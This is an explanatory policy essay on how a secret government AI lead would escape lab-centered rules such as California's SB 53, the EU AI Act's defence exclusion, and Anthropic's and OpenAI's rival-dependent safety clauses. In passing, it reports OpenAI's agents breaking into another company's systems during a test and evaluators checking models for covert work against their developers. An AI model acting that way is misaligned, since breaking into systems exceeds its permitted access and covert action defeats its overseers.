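# How a hidden state AI lead would undermine lab-centered AI governance

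## Lab-centered governance and the idea of a hidden state lead

Governments and companies have written most of their safety rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with a few frontier labs in mind. Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest publicly known capability. Lab-centered governance is the set of laws, tests and voluntary commitments that apply to these labs.

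Lab-centered governance assumes that the labs build the most capable AI systems. If a government had secretly built a better one, the labs could follow every rule while the most capable system was subject to none of them. Other governments would misjudge what that state could do, and a treaty that limited only the labs would not constrain it. People may also wrongly suspect a secret lead, and abandon sound rules or start a race because of a rumor.

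### Laws, frameworks, tests and accords

California enacted Senate Bill 53, a law on AI developers, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text in a database of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Heavier duties apply if the developer and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which broadly means the risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. When it deploys a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It must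 also send that office regular summaries, by default every three months, of the catastrophic risks it finds in internal deployment, which is its own use of models it has not released.

The published plan, or safety framework, began as a voluntary practice. Companies use frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to state publicly which capabilities trigger which safeguards. A company might decide, for instance, to guard a model more tightly than earlier ones once it can give expert help with a biological weapon. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published such frameworks, but complained that not all of them reported consistently enough. The act required the largest developers to publish a framework but let each define its own thresholds.

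Public institutes also test models before release. In the United States, this is done by a small body in the Commerce Department, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios reported in May 2026, in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the center evaluate their models before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic had held similar agreements since 2024. Outsiders now learn little from this testing. The Associated Press reported in November 2026, in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that the center had stopped publishing its research. It also reported that the center had a new name, no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

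Voluntary accords ask more of AI companies than the law does, but with less assurance that the companies will comply. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies to police themselves under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ABC News noted that by November his administration had not said how it would monitor them. The accord has still had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI gave four outside evaluators access to its internal systems and cited its commitments under the accord as a reason. Depending on the evaluation, they may see source code, training data and copies of models saved during training. One of the four, Apollo Research, will examine some unreleased models for signs that they could covertly work against their developer. This access allows much closer scrutiny than any published report, but only of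 companies that agree to it.

### Why the duties fall on laboratories

All these arrangements rest on the assumption that whoever governs the labs governs frontier AI. Britain's Labour Party, for example, promised in 2024 to regulate "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", a pledge quoted in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for four governing institutions, gives the reasoning. Only a few companies can carry out a frontier training run, and they do so only once or twice a year, so a government can watch them closely without burdening everyone else. It could require them to announce each run in advance, report large data centers and share their safety tests. It could also make access to large quantities of chips conditional on compliance, which, according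 to the proposal, should discourage secret runs. But that condition would not restrain a government developing its own AI, because the government could approve its own access to chips.

Lawmakers mostly use training compute to decide who counts as a frontier developer. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *From Turing to Tomorrow* calculates that the training compute of the most capable models grew by a factor of 786 million between 2010 and May 2024. Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger, but developers can count it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed SB 53, describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured. It cites the thresholds of 10^26 FLOP in President Biden's former executive order on AI and 10^25 FLOP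 in the European Union's AI Act.

AI chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a mixed stock of them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total computing speed. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents because each TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 at peak speed.

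A rough calculation connects the two measures. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a figure that follows from Epoch AI's table of large computing clusters. Assume, for illustration, that a training run achieves a third of this peak, since chips lose time waiting for data. Then

$$\text{training time in seconds} = \frac{\text{training compute}}{\text{number of chips} \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 10^{15}}$$

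A run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold, would take a single chip about 9,500 years. Ten thousand chips would need a little under a year, and a hundred thousand would need five weeks. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). All of them together could finish the run in about two days, though OpenAI cannot commit them all because it also needs them for customers and experiments. The threshold is therefore far below what a leading lab can reach with the computing power it now has, and a secret program could cross it and still be well behind the leading labs.

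Reaching the frontier takes money, chips and talent, and a few firms hold much of each. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Governments and universities used to run many of the leading machines, but Epoch AI found that the private share of AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The evidence on talent is more anecdotal. When Meta tried to catch up in late 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers very large pay packages and delivered soup to them by hand. Meta owned more computing power than OpenAI rented, so it evidently thought that chips alone would not be enough.

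This concentration is easy to overstate. The five best-equipped labs probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, based on estimates that Epoch AI itself calls tentative. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, so the firms that train the best models often don't own the hardware. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) also presents a theoretical model in which returns to scale diminish until small, cheap systems perform nearly as well as the largest ones. Rules for a few big developers would then miss many small ones, even without state secrecy. With a hidden state lead, very few developers would still be at the frontier, but the same rules would fail because one of those developers would be a government.

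A trained model is made up of numbers called weights, which are easy to copy. Anyone who steals them can run the model, given enough chips, without paying for the training. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to explain how they protect the weights of unreleased models.

### Four ways a state can stand to the frontier

A secret state program is AI development that a government runs or directs while concealing its existence or its results. A hidden state lead exists when such a program has more capable AI than any frontier lab and outsiders do not know it. This can happen even when the public knows about the office running the program, as long as its systems stay secret. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that in November 2026 experts urged the Pentagon to tell the public more about its newly renamed Super Intelligence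 Office, as it had done under the old name.

People who say a government is "ahead" in AI may mean any of four situations, which would affect governance in quite different ways.

The least dramatic is *purchase or theft*. A state that lags behind the labs buys or steals their models, as when state hackers and spy agencies used commercial models in 2025 and 2026. It can use a model for purposes the lab forbids, which may be dangerous, but the model is no more capable than the one everyone else can see. If the state obtains the stolen weights of an unreleased model, however, it has something the public lacks, and the model is as capable as it would be if the state had built it.

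A *narrow lead* is superiority in one field, such as cyber operations. An intelligence agency might train a specialized system on data that no company has, or adapt a lab's model to a single task. The agency would then be ahead of the labs and of anything publicly known in that field, which could matter a great deal to its targets. The labs' models would still be better at most other tasks, so outsiders would be right to judge general capability by them.

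A state has *privileged access* when it gets a lab's model earlier than the public does, or with fewer restrictions. Agreements on pre-release testing already provide early access for evaluation. Under SB 53, giving someone a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a government tester can have the model before the developer owes the public any report on it. As for restrictions, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. No court has tested the claim yet, but if it is true, a government with access to the experimental versions would have a tool that ordinary customers could not buy. *Dawn of the "national security"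 tier of AI*, a forum post that its writer presents as amateur opinion, predicts that the most capable AI will end up in a separate national security tier, through partnerships between the labs and the US government.

Even so, privileged access puts the state ahead of the public but not ahead of the lab, which made the model, still has it, and may well have a better one in training. A regulator who inspects the lab can find the model there, but may not learn what the government does with its copy.

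An *independent general lead* requires much more. The state must have used its own chips and people to train a model that outperforms the labs' models, including unreleased ones, across most tasks. A state model that beat every public product could still trail the systems inside OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the state might not know it.

| Situation | Ahead of public models in general capability? | Ahead of the labs in general capability? |
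|---|---|---|
| Purchase or theft of public models | No | No |
| Narrow lead | No, only in one field | No, only in one field |
| Privileged access | Yes | No |
| Independent general lead | Yes | Yes |

A state can move from one row to another. It could build a specialized cyber system from stolen weights, or use years of privileged access to train staff for a program that later becomes independent. Each row also requires different evidence. A leaked contract might establish privileged access, but it would not be evidence of an independent general lead.

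### What a hidden lead could disturb

A hidden state lead could disrupt three functions of lab-centered governance, and a false belief that such a lead exists could also harm each of them.

One aim of lab-centered governance is to apply rules where the risk is. California's legislators wanted SB 53 to keep pace with frontier AI and give warning of harm from the most advanced systems. If those systems belonged to a secret state program, the reports California received would describe less advanced ones. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The reports might still be useful, since criminals and businesses use the models available to them, which come from companies.

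The possibility of a hidden state lead also complicates threat assessment, the judgment of what an adversary can do. Analysts who treat the best public model as the upper limit of anyone's capability will underrate a state with an independent general lead, and may prepare for the wrong attack. If they instead take secrecy as a sign of strength, they will overrate a state that is only hiding its weakness. Both mistakes have Cold War precedents. Americans feared a Soviet missile lead that did not exist, and British codebreakers kept a real discovery in cryptography secret for decades.

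Two governments that agree to limit AI development also need a way to verify that each is keeping its word. Inspectors can visit companies whose names and data centers they know, but a government with a concealed program that is already ahead can open every known lab to them without giving up its lead. Even if neither government has such a program, mutual suspicion may keep them from signing an agreement or lead them to start secret programs of their own.

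## How far the EU AI Act and US state laws reach state programs

A law can apply to a secret state program only if it treats governments as developers and something the program does triggers a duty. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest because it can impose developer duties on public authorities. But most of those duties begin when a developer supplies AI to somebody else, and the Act exempts AI systems used only for defence or national security. A government that builds a model for its own spies or soldiers would almost certainly fall outside the Act, though a lab that builds the same model for that government might be covered.

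### Who has duties under the AI Act, and when

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A model is a trained program, such as the one behind a chatbot, and a system is a usable product that contains one or more models. Most of the Act regulates systems, according to what people use them for. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. *Top 10 impacts EU AI Act obligations general purpose models* quotes Recital 97, an explanatory paragraph before the Act's articles, which calls for a clear line between models and systems for legal certainty.

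Most duties under the EU AI Act fall on the provider. Article 3(3) defines a provider as a person, company, public authority, agency or other body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name (Pistillo 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). A defence ministry can therefore be a provider, whether its own staff or a contractor does the work.

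A provider has duties under the EU AI Act only if it does one of two things. The first is *placing on the market*, which means supplying a model or system in the Union for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. The second is *putting into service*, which means supplying a system for its first use, including the provider's own use in the Union. Under Article 2, either action triggers duties for systems, but only placing on the market does so for general-purpose models. The duties apply wherever the provider is based, so an American lab that sells in Europe has the same duties as a French one. A Chinese or American agency that trains a model at home and supplies nothing to Europe has no duties under the Act, however capable the model is.

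The EU AI Act's heaviest duties depend on training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for model providers, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones and poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold, but can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with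 fines since August 2026.

A ministry could reach 10^25 operations fairly easily. On the assumptions behind the earlier H100 calculation, 10,000 H100s would need about five weeks. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* puts the cost at tens of millions of euros, which is small for a defence budget. The threshold is therefore low enough to include a serious state program, and if the Act does not cover such a program, it will be for some other reason.

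A state program that leads only in a specialized field might fall outside the EU AI Act because its model isn't general enough. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines ESM3, a protein model, and concludes that the Act's systemic-risk rules probably can't cover it, even though such a model could make biological weapons easier to develop. The paper attributes this gap to ambiguities in the Act and the Commission's narrow reading of "general-purpose". The gap applies to companies as well as governments, and a specialized model for designing pathogens could fall outside the rules without anyone invoking national security.

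### The exclusion for defence and national security

Article 2(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2 Scope*, leaves national security to the member states, "regardless of the type of entity" that a state entrusts with the work. It also excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", again regardless of the type of entity, so a private contractor's battlefield software is as exempt as an army's own. Systems based outside the Union, such as a foreign ally's intelligence tool, are also excluded if their output is used inside the Union only for these purposes.

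A great deal depends on the word "exclusively". Recital 24, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* reproduces, explains how it applies to dual use:

- If a provider sells one system for both military and civilian purposes, the Act applies to it.
- If an army's system later goes to the police or a relief agency, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use, and whoever uses the system there must make it comply.
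- If an army adopts a civilian system, its military use stays outside the Act.

These rules seem sensible for a drone or a face-recognition tool, but they are harder to apply to a model that can both plan a bombing raid and summarize tax records. In January 2024, the Encompass commentary *The EU AI Act Could Hurt Military Innovation in Europe* warned that a purely military exemption would be "easier said than done".

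The exclusion may not cover general-purpose models. Its second part mentions only AI systems, while two other exclusions in the same article, for scientific research and for work done before release, mention both systems and models. The drafters evidently knew how to exclude models. The European Commission also states that the model rules apply to a model "regardless of what is or will be its ultimate use". On this reading, a lab keeps its duties for a model even if every system built on it is a weapon.

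A government could respond by citing the first part of Article 2(3), which isn't limited to systems. It could argue that a model built for its intelligence service is a national security matter at every stage, and that a duty to report it to Brussels would interfere with powers the member states have kept. The Commission's statement isn't specific to defence, and its guidelines aren't binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. The textual argument seems better for a model that a company sells, but the national security argument is much stronger for a model that never leaves the government.

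Legal scholars have argued more about whether the exclusion should be so broad. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, contends that it conflicts with the Court's 2020 *La Quadrature du Net* judgment. She reads the judgment as limiting the national security exception to activities that governments carry out alone, so that EU law applies once a state imposes duties on private firms in a field it covers. Because the Act also exempts private contractors, she thinks the Court might one day narrow the exclusion. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, use the same judgment to argue that lawmakers chose the exclusion and that the EU treaties never required it.

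The precedent may not apply as broadly as Vogiatzoglou hopes. The case was about telecommunications companies that stored customers' data for the authorities, whereas a lab chooses to sign a defence contract and supplies a product rather than the private records of millions of people. Even if she is right, a program run entirely by civil servants on government computers would remain exempt because it involves no private firm.

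Programs exempt from the AI Act may still be subject to other laws. Constantino and van der Linden describe a 2017 Dutch statute that requires the country's intelligence service to use accurate data and trustworthy algorithms. They doubt that every member state controls its agencies this well. These national rules mainly protect people from wrongful surveillance, and a service could follow them fully while training a model more capable than any lab's.

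### The same model built three ways

Suppose a developer in the EU uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that writes software, plans operations and answers questions in dozens of languages. That is twenty times the EU's systemic-risk threshold and twice California's threshold for a frontier developer. The table shows how the AI Act applies to the model in three cases.

| Step | A lab builds it for sale | A lab builds it under an exclusive defence contract | A ministry builds it for itself |
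|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a provider? | Yes, the lab | Yes, probably the lab | A public authority can be one |
| Does anything trigger the duties? | Yes, the sale | Probably, the paid delivery | Own use triggers the system rules; the model rules are doubtful |
| Is it above 10^25 operations? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the defence exclusion apply? | No | Yes for the system, unclear for the model | Yes for the system, very probably for the model |
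| Result | Full duties | Uncertain | Outside the Act |

A lab that builds a model for sale must notify the Commission while training is still under way, as soon as it knows the run will cross the threshold. If an army later buys access, the army's use is exempt, but the lab's duties remain.

The hardest case is an exclusive contract, in which the lab delivers the weights to the ministry's own data center and nobody else ever uses them. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, listed in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, include copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure. The ministry pays, so the activity is commercial. Read literally, the Act then requires the lab to notify the Commission of a classified project and to give its regulators technical documents on request. The ministry would surely object and cite the national security clause. It could also write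 the contract so that it becomes the provider itself, since the definition includes an authority that has a model developed under its own name. The lab's delivery might still count as a supply, but the lab would have a better argument that the duties belonged to the ministry.

When the ministry trains the model itself, its staff use it in a system put into service for the ministry's own needs. The Act would normally cover that system, but the defence exclusion exempts it. The model's status is slightly less clear. The ministry doesn't supply itself in the course of a commercial activity, so it hasn't placed the model on the market in the ordinary sense. Recital 97, however, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider puts it into service inside its own system. The recital makes an exception for purely internal uses, but according to the European Commission this doesn't extend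 to models with systemic risk. A determined lawyer could therefore argue that the Act's duties for model providers apply to the ministry. But a recital can't override an article, and a model that a state builds and keeps for its own defence is a very clear case of national security.

The ministry could also start from a model someone else trained. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an organization that modifies a model becomes a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For the model in this example, a third is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. A defence contractor could use 6 × 10^25 operations to specialize it for cyber attacks without becoming a provider under this rule, although a new model trained with that much compute would be well above the systemic-risk threshold.

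### Unreleased models inside companies

Anyone trying to detect a hidden state lead would need to know what the labs are using internally, and it isn't clear that the AI Act requires the labs to tell regulators.

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that the most capable models are often unreleased ones inside companies. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that had performed at gold-medal level on the most prestigious mathematics competition, and it did not plan to release that model for months. According to Pistillo, GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. A company may have good reasons to wait, such as safety testing, but it may also want to keep a model that speeds up its own research because selling it would help competitors catch up. AI Frontiers expects the gap between internal and public models to widen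 as AI does more of the research.

These examples show that labs have had better models than the public, sometimes for half a year. The claim that the gap is growing goes beyond these examples and is a forecast based on the companies' incentives. The same article's complaint that American policymakers are "flying blind" is also somewhat out of date, since California introduced regular reports on internal use a month later, in SB 53.

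AI companies' internal models matter to governments as well as regulators, because a foreign state that stole one could immediately catch up with the leading developers. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. It also reports that Google rated its protection of Gemini 2.5 at the second of five levels on a scale from RAND, a research institute. The fifth level is meant to stop the world's best attackers. If a state stole an internal model, the model's developer might be the only company able to recognize it.

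Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model that never leaves its developer. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, an evaluator to which OpenAI gave internal access, calls the question open but leans towards yes. His best argument is that a model usually needs tools, permissions and an interface to be useful inside a company, and these turn it into a system. Supplying that system for the company's own use counts as putting it into service, and under Recital 97 the model inside it then counts as placed on the market. He also objects that, under the opposite reading, the Act would regulate internal systems built on weaker, specialized models but not those built on the most capable general ones.

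There are three main objections to applying the EU AI Act to models that developers keep in-house. Article 2 covers general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market, which keeping a model in-house doesn't seem to do. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Finally, Article 2 exempts models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

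Pistillo tries to narrow the scientific exemption by borrowing from EU chemicals law, which treats small-scale experiments under controlled conditions more lightly than research aimed at a product. Training a model to misbehave in order to study misbehavior would then count as science, but using a model to improve the company's next product would not. He admits that the comparison has limits, since the particle collider at CERN is a huge project and still science. A government could exploit this by having a national research institute build a model solely for scientific work. The institute could claim the exemption without mentioning defence, although it would lose the claim as soon as an intelligence agency used the model for something else.

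The European Commission has only partly settled the matter. It counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the Union. A lab that uses an unreleased model to write the code of its public chatbot might well meet that test. The Commission had also promised to explain which duties apply during development, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's review of the final guidelines, found no significant explanation in them. Pistillo's argument is strongest when staff use the model in a lab's European offices. If a lab uses a model only in California, he has to rely on a clause about output used in the Union, which would apply if the lab shared the model's research results with European colleagues.

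### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act because, as Pistillo notes, it explicitly mentions internal use. It also has a different trigger from the AI Act. SB 53 covers a developer once it trains a large enough model, even if it never sells the model.

This changes the result for the exclusive defence contract. A large California lab that trains the 2 × 10^26 model for the Pentagon is a frontier developer from the moment training begins, even if the Pentagon is its only customer. But the public might learn little about the model, because SB 53 lets developers redact parts of their published documents to protect national security. The lab would have to explain how it manages the risk of criminals misusing the model, but the exception for lawful federal activity means it wouldn't have to do the same for the risks of the Pentagon's lawful use.

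If the Pentagon trained the model itself, SB 53 would not apply in practice. The law's heavier duties depend on annual revenue, and a government department has a budget instead. A government-funded front company with no sales would also avoid those duties, though it would still have the lighter duties of an ordinary frontier developer. Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 does not explicitly name public authorities among those it can cover.

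Even if California rewrote its definitions, it could not regulate a federal program. Under the US Constitution, a state can't impose its rules on federal agencies unless Congress allows it, a principle dating to the Supreme Court's 1819 decision in *McCulloch v. Maryland*. New York's and Illinois's laws on AI developers, the RAISE Act and SB 315, face the same limit whatever their compute or revenue thresholds. No American state has a practical way to inspect a foreign government's program either. State laws can still reveal something about the companies a secret program might buy from.

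### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, has an AI treaty that places duties directly on governments, so it suits state programs better than a law about companies does. But governments made sure the treaty would not interfere with their security services.

According to Constantino and van der Linden, an early draft of the convention would have let each country choose how to treat national security. A December 2023 draft exempted only systems that protect "essential" national security interests, which would have invited argument about which interests were essential. The final convention doesn't require a country to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, and it excludes national defence.

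Activities covered by the national security exemption must still respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights law. Vogiatzoglou points out that European states also remain bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exemption for national security. Someone harmed by a secret AI system could in principle sue, but they would first have to find out that the system existed, and a court would then decide whether the state had violated somebody's rights. A capable model in a guarded data center may violate nobody's rights until the state uses it, so human rights law would give other countries no warning of a lead.

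### When states buy from regulated firms

Defenders of the present laws can reply that these laws reach defence AI indirectly. Armies and spy agencies seldom build advanced AI alone. They buy it from companies that also sell to banks and hospitals, and those companies must follow the civilian rules. Vogiatzoglou argues that security agencies may lack the money and skills to develop systems without industry, and that a company may find it unprofitable to build a separate version for them just to avoid the Act. If the company sells the same system to the police and the intelligence service, the whole product has to comply.

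Some evidence suggests that suppliers can influence what governments do. Besliu (2026), in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, reports that Anthropic resisted pressure from the Pentagon to remove safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The AI Act did not cause that resistance, and another supplier might have agreed to the Pentagon's demands. Still, the Pentagon had to negotiate because it wanted models it had not built itself.

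The experts Besliu interviewed also disagreed about what happens inside the exempt sector. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told her that defence systems already have to pass procurement and certification standards that are mandatory in practice. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organization PAX doubted that this was enough for systems that keep changing. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argued that checking a military system when it enters civilian life is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how its developers gathered the data and trained the model. Procurement standards can make a weapon more reliable, but they are the buyer's own standards, and a government that wants to hide what it has bought can apply them without telling anyone.

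The defence projects that the EU funds openly are consistent with states depending on industry for AI. Besliu describes two, FaRADAI with a budget of €18 million and EU-GUARDIAN with €13.5 million, both involving companies that also develop dual-use AI. Either budget would pay for at most about one training run at the 10^25 threshold. Neither project is a frontier program, and nothing suggests that either is close to overtaking the labs. Even so, no EU institution has the authority to track what happens to such systems after the projects end.

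The indirect influence weakens as a state becomes a more valuable customer. A ministry that buys a standard product gets a model that has gone through the civilian tests. If it can pay for an exclusive version, the supplier no longer has a commercial reason to keep that version within the civilian rules, and the law is unclear about whether the supplier must. A ministry that holds the weights can remove the safeguards itself. The influence disappears when the state stops buying, and Vogiatzoglou makes an exception for systems that a state develops and runs entirely on its own. An independent general lead requires such systems. A state that steals the weights also has no supplier whose terms it must follow.

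## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Some companies' safety frameworks make part of their safeguards depend on what other developers do. Anthropic promises to hold back its most capable models if it is clearly ahead, but not if a rival is close behind. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival has a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. To apply such clauses, a company must know its rivals' capabilities and safeguards, and a secret state program would hide both.

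### When Anthropic would still pause

Anthropic used to make its central promise without mentioning rivals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, the company replaced that promise in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to take the industry-wide measures alone.

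Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps this structure and includes three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model and no competitor is close | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
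| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can show that it has contained the risk | Strong evidence about all of them | To match or exceed their safety measures, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Strong evidence | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Under Anthropic's policy, a model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. In February, Anthropic (2026) reported in its log of policy changes that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet an older, lower threshold for automated research, but that it was becoming harder to be sure of this.

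Anthropic's policy doesn't define "competitor". It mostly discusses companies and "AI developers", and it mentions states mainly as attackers who might steal or misuse a model. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, clearly thinks of states as rivals too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says one reason not to halt development is to stop authoritarian states from building AI first. He would help decide how to apply the policy, so Anthropic would probably count a foreign state program as a competitor.

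The first commitment sets different standards of evidence for starting and ending a delay. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is alone, but the duty ends once it no longer *believes* it has a significant lead. Doubt about a rival therefore weakens this commitment. It also weakens the second, which doesn't apply if even one competitor's safeguards are unknown.

In April 2026, Anthropic made explicit that it can still pause when neither commitment applies. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. They explain their reasoning in a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They may argue that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead,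 the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help oversee the company.

If Anthropic relies even partly on that argument when it judges the industry's overall risk to be high, the report must also describe what the company knows about its competitors' models and safeguards and how this affected its decision. Anthropic may redact the public version, including for national security reasons, but it must disclose that it has done so and try to give a brief reason.

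### When OpenAI may lower its safeguards

By contrast, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, published in April 2025, applies safeguards by default, and OpenAI needs evidence about a rival to lower them. The framework rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical in fields such as cyber operations. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development.

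The clause on rivals covers "another frontier AI model developer" that develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. This wording could include a government. A shorter version of the clause, quoted by Fortune (2025), mentions only a developer that "releases" such a system. A secret program might never release anything, so whether the clause applies to it could depend on which wording is used.

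OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It may then lower its safeguards in that field only if it meets three conditions:

- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support this claim.

An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. When the group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other developers' deployed models already create, using public evidence of their safeguards. This routine assessment doesn't require a public announcement, so rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions even when the company doesn't invoke the clause.

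OpenAI is revising the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on the rewrite in August, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. The old framework was still in use on September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used it to rate the Astra model Critical for cyber operations. Astra was the company's first model at that level, so the clause on rivals already matters in practice. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the company's new training practices as still in progress.

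People outside OpenAI also have reason to ask who now makes these assessments. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a review process that may involve the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

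Google DeepMind took a looser approach in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. The warning set no standard of proof and included no promise to announce a change. Google has since revised the framework, so its current terms may differ.

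### The companies' reasons and the critics' objections

Anthropic justifies its approach as a response to a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a cautious company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the cautious company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation hasn't arisen yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

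*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes a second reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic could face expensive safeguards or even a pause if it declared that a model had crossed a threshold. That gave it an incentive to stay silent, and staying silent could have misled the public about the risk.

OpenAI unilaterally paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 and later cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it chose to pause without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards.

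Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November, also citing safety. Both companies have held back while competition continued, but a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses.

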